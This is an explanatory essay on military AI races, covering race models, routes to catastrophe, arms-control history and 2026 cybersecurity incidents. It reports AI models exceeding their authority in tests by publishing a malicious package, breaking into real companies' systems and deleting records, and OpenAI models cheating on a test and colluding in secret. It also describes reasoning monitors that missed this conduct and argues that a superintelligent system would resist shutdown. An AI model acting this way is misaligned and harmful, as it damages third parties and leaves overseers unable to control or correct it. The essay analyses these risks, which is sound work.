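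If enmity is high and the follower's inferior technology still has a reasonable chance of winning, the follower gambles on deploying early because it expects to lose otherwise. Catching up would let it get the same performance with less risk, so the overall danger would fall. A follower that is hopelessly behind gives up, which is also fairly safe. If this is right, an American lead that leaves China behind but still able to compete could be more dangerous than a tie.

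Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can raise the total risk. In one example with low enmity, both states use the most powerful version they can build whenever the chance of a disaster is below about 17 percent per attempt. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the follower waits, and above 20 percent the leader waits too. If safety research cuts the chance from 21 percent to 16 percent, each use becomes safer, but both states stop waiting and the overall chance of disaster rises.

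This is a reason to be careful with modest safety improvements, but not to give up on safety research. Once a technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce total risk. Improvements are also more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states would have deployed the dangerous version anyway. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reducing enmity never makes a disaster more likely.

### What one developer can achieve alone

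Several models from 2026 address whether a single developer's caution makes much difference. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster that someone else caused.

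If a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals have less reason to hurry and should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about one company slowing down alone. He modeled three equal companies moving from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, the companies take 18 months if they race, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits research equally for all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and most of the benefit disappears.

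Gan borrowed the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both are assumptions, so the results illustrate the size of the effect rather than predict it. The common rule is also very strict. By Gan's formula, stretching 18 months to 69 means cutting the share of each company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable from half to less than a tenth of one percent, which nearly halts that work. The cut has to be this large because computing power keeps growing in the model, so halving the share delays the finish by only about four months.

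Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The audits could lower the risk by making companies take more care, but each company would gain as much from speeding up as before. In the model, even making every company raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent.

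Restraint by one side may achieve more when that side is clearly ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race, with a 15 percent chance of disaster if they win, or pause to make their AI completely safe. A state that pauses can still win. Suppose that the winner takes everything and that the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. With little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that the leader should pause whatever the follower does. The follower should race unless it thinks the harm from a disaster would be almost four times the benefit of a safe win. If the follower races while the leader pauses, the leader still wins about 81 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 3 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race.

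When the two states are level, both are under more pressure to race. Under the same assumptions, both race if a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each should pause only if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt over using AI in battle. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also described the race to build superintelligence as a problem of trust, and concluded that cooperation was achievable.

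### What the results depend on

Nearly all of these results assume that safety work slows developers down, which is often true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. But some safety work also makes a product better. A model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and more useful to an army, so competition should encourage that kind of work. These results apply best to precautions that a customer would not notice, such as tests for rare failures.

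Going first can also be a disadvantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms may delay to learn from their rivals' experiments, which could leave too few willing to go first. They expected a race to the bottom to be more likely when firms' technologies are similar.

The assumption of a single winner matters just as much. If a country can survive coming second, *e* is low, and a small lead is enough for the leader to choose complete safety. This is probably the normal case for military AI, because a country whose drones are a year behind can usually catch up or find another defense. A single winner is more plausible if AI could do most AI research itself and so quickly widen its developer's lead.

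Assuming a single winner also means that only the winner's precautions count, but in practice both sides test dangerous systems during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when both sides' precautions count, each side takes less care, because its precautions slow it down just as much but provide only part of the overall safety. In the version of the model where neither side knows its own capability, if both sides' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, each side chooses as little as 55 percent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted.

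Finally, most of the models assume that a disaster would harm everyone. Tan (2025) argued in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this makes the size of the disaster irrelevant to a state already in a race. In a simplified version of the argument, a state gains 1 by being first with a safe system, gains nothing if its rival is first, and loses *D* in a disaster. Whoever deploys first causes a disaster with probability *p*. Deploying first is worth (1 − *p*) − *pD*, and waiting for the rival to deploy is worth −*pD*. The difference is 1 − *p*, so the state does better by deploying first, however large *D* is.

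This holds only if waiting does not reduce the risk. Suppose that when one state waits, its rival takes more care, and the chance of disaster falls from 30 percent to 20. Deploying first is now worth 0.7 − 0.3*D* and waiting is worth −0.2*D*, so the state should wait if *D* is more than 7. Tan acknowledged that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in another model of the race, found that cooperation could be stable if the harm from a disaster would exceed the benefit of being first. He said the results differed because they modeled states deciding whether to start a race, while he modeled states already in one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, also identified shared existential risk as a possible basis for cooperation, after finding that several other factors made the competition worse.

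If a disaster ruined only the team that caused it, a follower would have a good reason to wait. If the follower could finish safely by itself after the leader's disaster, the leader in the two-team race with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6 could choose safety of about 0.81 instead of 0.5. Many weapons accidents are closer to this case. The Patriot failures in 2003, for instance, killed American and British airmen and did Iraq no harm. The shared disaster in these models better describes an AI system that escapes everyone's control.

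## How a military race could lead to catastrophe with advanced AI

An AI system is more likely to escape everyone's control if it is very capable and people have given it a lot of access. A drone that picks the wrong target can do damage only within its range, and only until its battery or explosives run out. A program that can plan operations, write code and break into networks has fewer limits, because it can do many jobs at once and might copy itself onto other computers. Researchers worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work, which nobody has built yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that many experts now expect artificial general intelligence within a decade, and that superintelligence could follow soon afterwards.

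Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, described how military competition could lead from today's weapons to catastrophe. AI speeds up combat until officers cannot follow it, so they hand more decisions to it to keep up. In their illustrative story, leaders on every side would prefer less automation, but none of them trusts the others to hold back. One system then mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates, and the other side's machines respond.

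They also explained why a leader who understood the danger might accept it. Suppose that giving superhuman AI more control over weapons carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, while refusing carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Let victory be worth 100, defeat 0 and extinction −*X*. If AI that stays under control guarantees victory, using it is worth 90 − 0.1*X* and refusing is worth 1. The leader should then take the gamble unless *X* is more than 890, which would put extinction about nine times as far below defeat as victory is above it. If refusing carried a 50 percent chance of defeat, the threshold would be 400. Leaders who overestimate what they would lose by holding back will therefore accept dangers that better-informed leaders would refuse.

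*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls competition a risk amplifier because it makes other failures more likely and more severe but does not cause a disaster by itself. Researchers have described four main ways this could happen in a military race, which rest on quite different assumptions.

### Misaligned AI with weapons and authority

The most direct route to catastrophe has four steps:

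1. A military lets AI run some of its weapons, networks or staff work, and the AI does the job well.
2. Rivals do the same, and operations become too fast for people to direct.
3. Commanders give the AI wider authority, including authority to strike back.
4. The AI pursues a goal its operators did not intend, using the weapons and access they gave it.

Governments have considered the third step before. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside cite a 2014 leak about MonsterMind, a system the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. It might eventually have launched counterattacks without human approval.

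The fourth step can happen without malice. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding behavior they want. Rendall and colleagues point out that a system may find unintended ways to earn the reward, and that very different goals can produce the same good behavior in training. A system could then behave differently in a war than it did in training, because the conditions are different.

For this to become a catastrophe, the misalignment must survive testing, the system must control enough force to do enormous damage, and people must be unable to cut it off in time. Competition makes all three more likely, because militaries test less, give systems more access, and could lose an advantage by shutting one down. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A faulty targeting program on a military's own servers could kill many people, but an officer could still unplug it. Rendall and colleagues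 argue that a superintelligent system would have reason to prevent this, because being switched off would stop it from achieving almost any goal. Their argument is still about systems that do not exist, whereas there is now good evidence that misbehavior can survive testing.

### Models that broke into real systems

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic published the most detailed account in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

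In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with a disposable email address and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package. Claude then used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

The model kept writing in its reasoning that none of this was real. Anthropic's researchers reran it from several points in the record, adding clearer signs that it was on the real internet. It then more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

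Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed because the company had a similar name to the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Other companies had similar cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's incident, like Anthropic's, to a configuration error, but reports that an OpenAI agent got onto the internet by itself through a previously unknown vulnerability. According to Fortune (2026), two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. They had used an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge. Google confirmed that Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, according to a news story quoted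 on Willison's weblog (2026).

Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything and safeguards would probably block it. But a military would ask for cyberattacks and might want those safeguards removed. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic already allowed offensive cyber operations, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover them. If a military model wrongly reasoned that a neutral country's power grid was a permitted target, it could cause an international crisis while trying to follow its operators' instructions.

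The incidents also show how hard it is to find such problems in advance. Anthropic's pre-release tests found no sign of misbehavior this severe. When the company later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness, they missed the Mythos 5 case because, based on the model's reasoning, they also classified the environment as simulated. If the developer could not find the problem, the Pentagon is unlikely to find one like it within the 30 days Hegseth allows for adopting a new model.

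However, these cases are much weaker evidence that an AI would turn its weapons on its own side. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to hide its actions or worked with other agents. The models recklessly pursued someone else's goal, which is enough to cause an accident but not to seize power.

A military could also avoid some of the confusion by giving its AI clear and truthful instructions. None of the prompts in the four incidents said which systems Claude was allowed to attack, and all of them falsely said that it had no internet access. When researchers gave Opus 4.7 clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. But truthful instructions may not be enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5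 took unauthorized actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two later models did so about 30 percent. Anthropic is not sure how well these rates would carry over to the real world, but a rate near 30 percent would be far too high for a weapon.

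### Handing over control one task at a time

People could also lose control to machines that have no hidden goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because they need them. Every government depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on taxpayers, who take less part in politics as a result. If AI did most of the work, governments would depend less on all three groups.

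Military competition gives states a reason to keep handing decisions to AI even if they dislike the likely result. Suppose an army lets AI schedule repairs, then distribute ammunition, and then decide which units to reinforce. Each change saves time and is easy to justify. Ten years later, the officers who knew how to do this work have retired, and the army cannot switch the system off without becoming much weaker than its rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) likewise expected people to lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, under which AI could start some steps while a person monitors it, is a small handover of this kind that is still easy to reverse.

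Automated forces would also remove an old protection against tyranny. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who needs them cannot treat the communities they come from too badly. Machines that reliably obeyed orders would free the ruler from both limits. Better alignment would therefore not solve this problem and could make it worse. Such forces would clearly appeal to a leader such as Xi Jinping, who, in Lim's account, has turned to AI partly because he distrusts his commanders.

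This route to catastrophe is possible even if AI improves gradually. AI would have to become better or cheaper than people at nearly all the work that states depend on, and returning that work to people would have to require sacrifices that no government would accept. People would also have to lose their other means of influence, such as votes, courts and property.

That last condition is open to doubt. In many democracies few citizens serve in the armed forces, yet voters still control the military through elected governments. Kulveit and colleagues answered this kind of objection by arguing that the changes would reinforce each other. Companies that profited from replacing people would use the money to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to object. They also wrote that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

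*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. A war over Taiwan, for example, could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips, and a state whose institutions had decayed might be unable to continue the research.

### Automating AI research in secret

AI agents already do an important part of the engineering behind new AI models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were concerned about the next stage, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. They imagined 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast as it is today, a decade of progress would take a year.

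If AI progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and a 30-day safety test would use up ten months of it. A government that believed this would be very reluctant to stop for tests, and even more reluctant to let a rival start first.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought a state that began such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it. This is a confident prediction about something that has never happened. The safeguards on current models are unreliable, though, and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. The same AI researchers could also work on safety, which might then advance just as quickly. But a project can easily measure whether a new model is more capable, whereas a flawed safety method may look successful until it fails. A hurried project is therefore likely to make faster progress on capabilities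 than on safety.

Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy, which would hinder both public debate and cooperation between countries on safety. Secrecy could also leave incidents undiscovered. Anthropic found the fourth of its incidents only after it noticed some overlooked records while gathering material for METR, an independent research group that had agreed to investigate. A classified project would have fewer outsiders asking for its records.

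A secret military project can still check its risks carefully. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists on the secret Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, the physicist Arthur Compton said that a risk above three in a million would be too high, and the test went ahead after calculations suggested it was lower. The physicists could do these calculations because they understood the relevant laws well enough. Nobody can yet calculate the risk of catastrophe from an AI that designs its own successors.

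This kind of catastrophe is possible only if AI can take over almost all research without being held back by a shortage of chips or slow experiments, and if safety work lags behind. If AI research only doubles in speed, governments will have much more time to notice trouble and less to gain from taking risks.

### Attacking a rival's project

A government that expects to lose the race may try to stop the leader instead of speeding up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that this was already the situation between the superpowers, and they wanted to make deliberate use of it. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project first. They described these stages of escalation:

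1. Spies learn what the rival's project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage its software, data or training.
3. Hackers openly attack its data centers or their power supply.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy the buildings.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes other targets.

They expected states to rely mostly on cyberattacks. Data centers are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in. They thought that if every government understood this, none would dare to seek a monopoly, and superintelligence would arrive later.

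The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A state threatens nuclear retaliation against an attack that everyone would recognize, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival's project succeeds and therefore has to guess how close it is. If analysts watched 40 large data centers, and each year had a 5 percent chance of mistaking any one center's ordinary work for a dangerous project, they would raise two false alarms a year on average. Engineers at those centers might also blame a foreign government for their own bug, because training a large model often goes wrong for innocent reasons. Such failures also give a saboteur cover.

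Sabotage would lead to a catastrophic war only if a rival believed that an AI project would give its owner a decisive advantage, discovered the project in time and was able to damage it. The victim would also have to retaliate hard. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this is likely at present. Many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not attack, although the danger was much easier to see than that of AI research.

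They were less confident about a later stage. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining an advantage, and clear signs that one country's AI was rapidly improving itself might frighten leaders just as much. They also thought an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

### Whether winning the race would be worth it

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first. The case for such a race depends on the assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that rival governments know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions and argues that they make the race self-defeating.

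An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it overcomes that power's ability to retaliate. A rival that knows this has good reason to attack a superintelligence project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman saw only three ways to avoid such an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but its data centers would be hard to hide. Or the rival might think it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Spying by the rival would not help the leader either, because the rival would catch up if it could steal the research and have more reason to attack if it could not.

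A state that got past this danger would face another, because an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the state's own. Katzke and Futerman added that only a very rapid jump in ability would produce such an advantage, since rivals would match or stop gradual progress, and that a rapid jump would leave the least time to develop controls. Even if the AI obeyed its operators, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their own government, so an American project meant to protect democracy might end it.

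They concluded that the race is a stag hunt, which they called a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*. A state should therefore hold back if *p* is above 1/9, a much lower threshold than the 2/3 in the earlier game about using AI in battle.

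The result depends heavily on the value of 2 for building superintelligence alone, which makes that outcome nearly as bad as a race. An official who thought that the United States could probably control its own system might give that outcome a 9, and *p* would then have to be above 1/2. With any value over 10, the United States would do better to race regardless of what China did.

Katzke and Futerman gave another example in which a rational state would race. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they should build it, unless they could reduce the chance of China building one to 5 percent. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore supports finding out what a rival is doing more than it supports trusting that rival.

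A state may want better AI without expecting a decisive advantage from it. Katzke and Futerman agreed that this is a different aim. Their argument does not apply to most of what Hegseth ordered in January, such as drone swarms and software for staff officers. It applies more to the "decisive and enduring AI advantage" that Trump promised in NSPM-11, if he meant one that no rival could withstand.

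Another reply is that nuclear powers would probably not attack each other over AI, which makes a race less likely to cause a war. But the main reason for thinking so is that leaders do not take superintelligence seriously, and officials with that view have little reason to race for it. The other dangers of a race would remain in any case. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, states have less reason to fear a rival's lead in AI, but also less to gain from winning the race.

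Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the danger of misalignment. He wanted the United States to build "a healthy lead" and then use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues objected that his plan relied on China not attacking first and on Washington caring about safety once it was ahead. They wrote that the Trump administration had shown little concern about alignment. But they agreed with him that superintelligence could help a dictatorship last indefinitely.

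### The risk of slowing down alone

None of these arguments shows that a country should slow down if its rivals will not. If the United States stopped and China continued, a less careful government might build the first superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rejected a voluntary moratorium partly for this reason. Its proponents would halt development once AI showed dangerous abilities such as hacking, but militaries want those abilities, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

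How much the United States would give up by slowing down depends on how large its lead is and whether China is also racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that US-associated actors have almost entirely constructed and promoted the story of such a race. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which it would be unlikely to do if it consistently believed that the two countries were in this race. But public behavior would not reveal a secret project, and the Chinese military is clearly interested in AI.

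Many people in the industry would like to slow down together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic cited its own incidents as a reason to support a coordinated, verifiable approach.

Amodei opposes a general pause, but he called for a slowdown in September. In November he went further and proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. AI companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

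The wait would use up some of the American lead. Suppose American and Chinese companies each produce a much stronger model every six months, and the Americans are nine months ahead. If a 90-day wait delayed each American model by three months, the lead would be gone after three models. With a 60-day wait, it would last for four. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because engineers could do other work in the meantime, and the wait might prevent an accident that would cause a much longer delay. But a country could not follow such a rule indefinitely unless its rivals slowed down too, which is why the employees asked for an international effort.

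Critics have attacked these ideas from both sides. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that large companies were seeking rules to protect themselves from competitors. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the rules, although the government could use the same powers to block Anthropic's own training. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic and three other companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei and ban superintelligence.

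A law that applied only to private companies would do little about a classified government project, which could skip any wait the law required and would have fewer outsiders checking its work.

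## When militaries have held back, and what an AI agreement would need

An AI slowdown that bound governments as well as companies would require an agreement between rivals that could survive a war. Governments have tried to limit many weapons, with mixed results, and skeptics argue that no military gives up a weapon that works. Poison gas, biological weapons, submarines and blinding lasers are well-documented cases, and the reasons the limits held or failed are fairly clear in each.

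### Poison gas

At The Hague in 1899, most of the major powers promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. The United States refused to sign. In April 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Germany could argue that it had kept its promise because the cylinders were not projectiles. Britain used gas five months later. By the end of the war, gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured more than a million.

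The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited any use of poisonous gas in war. States could still make and store it, and many reserved the right to use it if an enemy used it first. Nobody inspected their stocks. Even so, Germany, Britain and the United States held large amounts of gas throughout the Second World War and did not use it against one another on the battlefield.

Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason Germany and the Allies held back from using gas in the Second World War. Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than any gas the Allies had, but its leaders wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. President Roosevelt publicly promised in 1943 to answer any gas attack in kind. When Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to consider using gas on German cities, they advised against it, partly because they expected Germany to do the same to British cities.

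Gas was also less useful than it had seemed in 1915. Soldiers had since been given masks, and an army that contaminated the ground in front of it slowed its own advance. Gas worked best against people who had neither masks nor gas to retaliate with. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Nazi Germany murdered millions of people with it in death camps while holding back from using it on the battlefield.

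The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "no gas" is a simple rule that enemies can follow without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much and where. An accident could still have broken the rule. In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship at Bari, Italy, that was secretly carrying mustard gas in case the Allies needed to retaliate. The gas killed dozens of people, and doctors did not know at first what they were treating. If Allied commanders had concluded that the bombers had dropped the gas, they might have retaliated.

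### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, even though the United States had a working program and tests over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas. The weapons probably worked, but the United States did not need them. Disease acts slowly and can spread to the attacker's own troops, and the United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

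Nixon's advisers had another reason for giving up germ weapons, which runs against the logic of an arms race. The United States had the lead, so it had the most to lose if others copied its work. Germ weapons are cheap, and American research could have shown poorer countries how to kill on a scale that otherwise only nuclear powers could manage.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited states from developing, producing or storing biological weapons, but it included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height, many of them in an organization that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit the military's role until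 1992.

American officials suspected the Soviets of cheating but did not restart their own germ weapons program. The United States could keep its promise even though the Soviets broke theirs, because its defense depended so little on germ weapons. A government that had given up a weapon it relied on would have found this much harder.

Negotiators later spent years trying and failing to add inspections to the convention. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, give three reasons in their June 2026 paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Companies as well as governments do the research, many countries can now do it, and most of it has peaceful uses. All three reasons also apply to AI, which Fujimoto and Benz expect to be even harder to check because software is intangible and changes quickly.

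### Submarines

Under the old rules of naval war, a warship could sink a merchant ship only after stopping it and making sure the crew was safe. A submarine that surfaced to do this lost its main protection, and a merchant ship with a single gun could sink it. The submarine also had no room for prisoners.

Germany dropped the rules in February 1915. It largely restored them after American protests, especially over the liner *Lusitania*, whose sinking killed nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them American. The German naval staff then calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would defeat Britain in five months. Germany dropped the rules again in February 1917, knowing that the United States would probably enter the war but expecting to win first. The United States entered in April. British ships began sailing in protected convoys, and Britain survived.

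In 1936 the main naval powers confirmed that submarines had to follow the rules, and Germany joined them. Hitler initially ordered his navy to comply. On September 3, 1939, a few hours after Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, killing more than 100 people. Its captain had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed ship. The British government concluded that Germany had abandoned the rules, and within months attacking without warning had become German policy. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which gave German captains further reason to attack this way. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

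The rule was clear, but a submarine that obeyed it was almost useless. Requiring human approval could likewise make a drone almost useless if the enemy can jam its radio link. The sinking of the *Athenia* also shows that one mistaken attack can end restraint when the other side cannot tell whether it was ordered.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army was known to have used one in a war. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with especially cruel or indiscriminate effects. Before the ban, a Chinese company had offered a blinding laser for sale, and the US Army had been developing one that fitted on a rifle.

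Militaries gave up little, because they had many other ways to disable a soldier. They also had to consider their own soldiers' eyesight, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had campaigned on what it would mean for thousands of veterans to come home blind.

The wording of the ban on blinding lasers is fairly weak. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, so armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, and nobody inspects their lasers. The ban has apparently held anyway. That is encouraging for bans on other weapons that few militaries want, but it is little evidence that militaries would give up weapons they consider important.

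### What made the difference

| Case | Military value | Fear of retaliation | Clear line | Way to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1915 | Seemed high | Weak | No, covered only projectiles | Victims could tell | Failed |
| Gas between the major powers, 1939–45 | Limited | Strong | Yes | Victims could tell | Held on the battlefield |
| Biological weapons after 1972 | Low for nuclear powers | Strong | Mostly, though defensive research stayed legal | None | The US complied and the Soviet Union cheated |
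| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | High | Too weak to stop them | Yes, but impractical | Survivors could tell | Failed in both wars |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Moderate | Partly | Doctors could probably tell | Held |

Low military value seems to have helped past arms limits most, but it isn't necessary. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on nuclear missiles, which both considered vital. They could do so because each kept enough missiles to deter the other and could count the other's missiles. Militaries can therefore agree to limit useful weapons, contrary to what the skeptics claim, but such limits need much better verification than bans on weapons nobody wants.

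The cases also differ in what has to be checked. A ban on using a weapon can sometimes work without inspectors, because soldiers can tell when they have been attacked with mustard gas. A ban on owning a weapon needs inspectors, as the Soviet biological weapons program showed. A limit on autonomy is unusual because it applies to use, yet victims cannot tell whether the enemy has broken it, since a soldier who survives a drone attack does not know whether a person chose the target.

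Five examples cannot prove a general rule, and historians still argue about why Hitler did not use gas. The examples are more useful as a list of what an AI agreement might lack.

### How autonomous weapons compare

Autonomous weapons resemble submarines more than blinding lasers, because an army facing heavy jamming, as in Ukraine, has a strong reason to want them. They are less useful where targets are camouflaged or civilians are nearby, because current software makes too many mistakes.

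The threat of retaliation in kind would also deter less than it did with gas. A city that had escaped gas attacks had a great deal to lose from the first one, but an army already under attack by piloted drones has less to lose if the enemy's drones start choosing targets themselves. Both sides could still fear that two automated forces would start fighting by accident, but no such battle has happened yet, so neither side knows from experience how seriously to take that risk.

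The simplest limit, a ban on all autonomous weapons, is no longer available because ships and bases have used automatic defenses for decades. Governments have not agreed on a different limit. The Cove compares the formulas that Australia's military partners use. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain "appropriate human oversight", and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control". Two countries could agree to any of these formulas and still disagree about whether a particular drone complied.

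Narrower rules would be easier to recognize. Governments could agree that autonomous weapons may attack equipment but not people. The Pentagon already does something close to this by making approval easier for supervised defenses. Governments could also forbid these weapons in cities. Such rules would barely restrict a navy defending itself against missiles, but they would restrict an army fighting infantry much more, so the army would be under more pressure to break them.

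### How frontier models compare

Frontier models are harder to limit than a single-purpose weapon such as a blinding laser, because a headquarters can use the same model to summarize reports and to rank targets. A rule against "military AI" would be too broad, since it would cover payroll software. A rule against "AI that decides" would be too narrow, since it would allow a model whose recommendations officers always accept.

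Nuclear launch is the main exception. "Only a person may decide to use a nuclear weapon" is nearly as simple as "no gas", and governments give up little by agreeing to it, since few leaders want to hand over that decision. The rule is much less clear when a model is used to interpret radar data and warn a president of incoming missiles.

Biological weapons may be the closest precedent for the most capable future AI systems. A system that nobody can reliably control could harm its owner, as an infectious germ could, and rivals could steal or copy what the leader develops. Those same risks gave Nixon good reasons to end the US biological weapons program while it was ahead. But germ weapons had no customers outside the military, while companies earn billions of dollars from frontier models, and a secret AI program might gain its owner far more than the Soviet Union gained from its secret germ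 weapons program.

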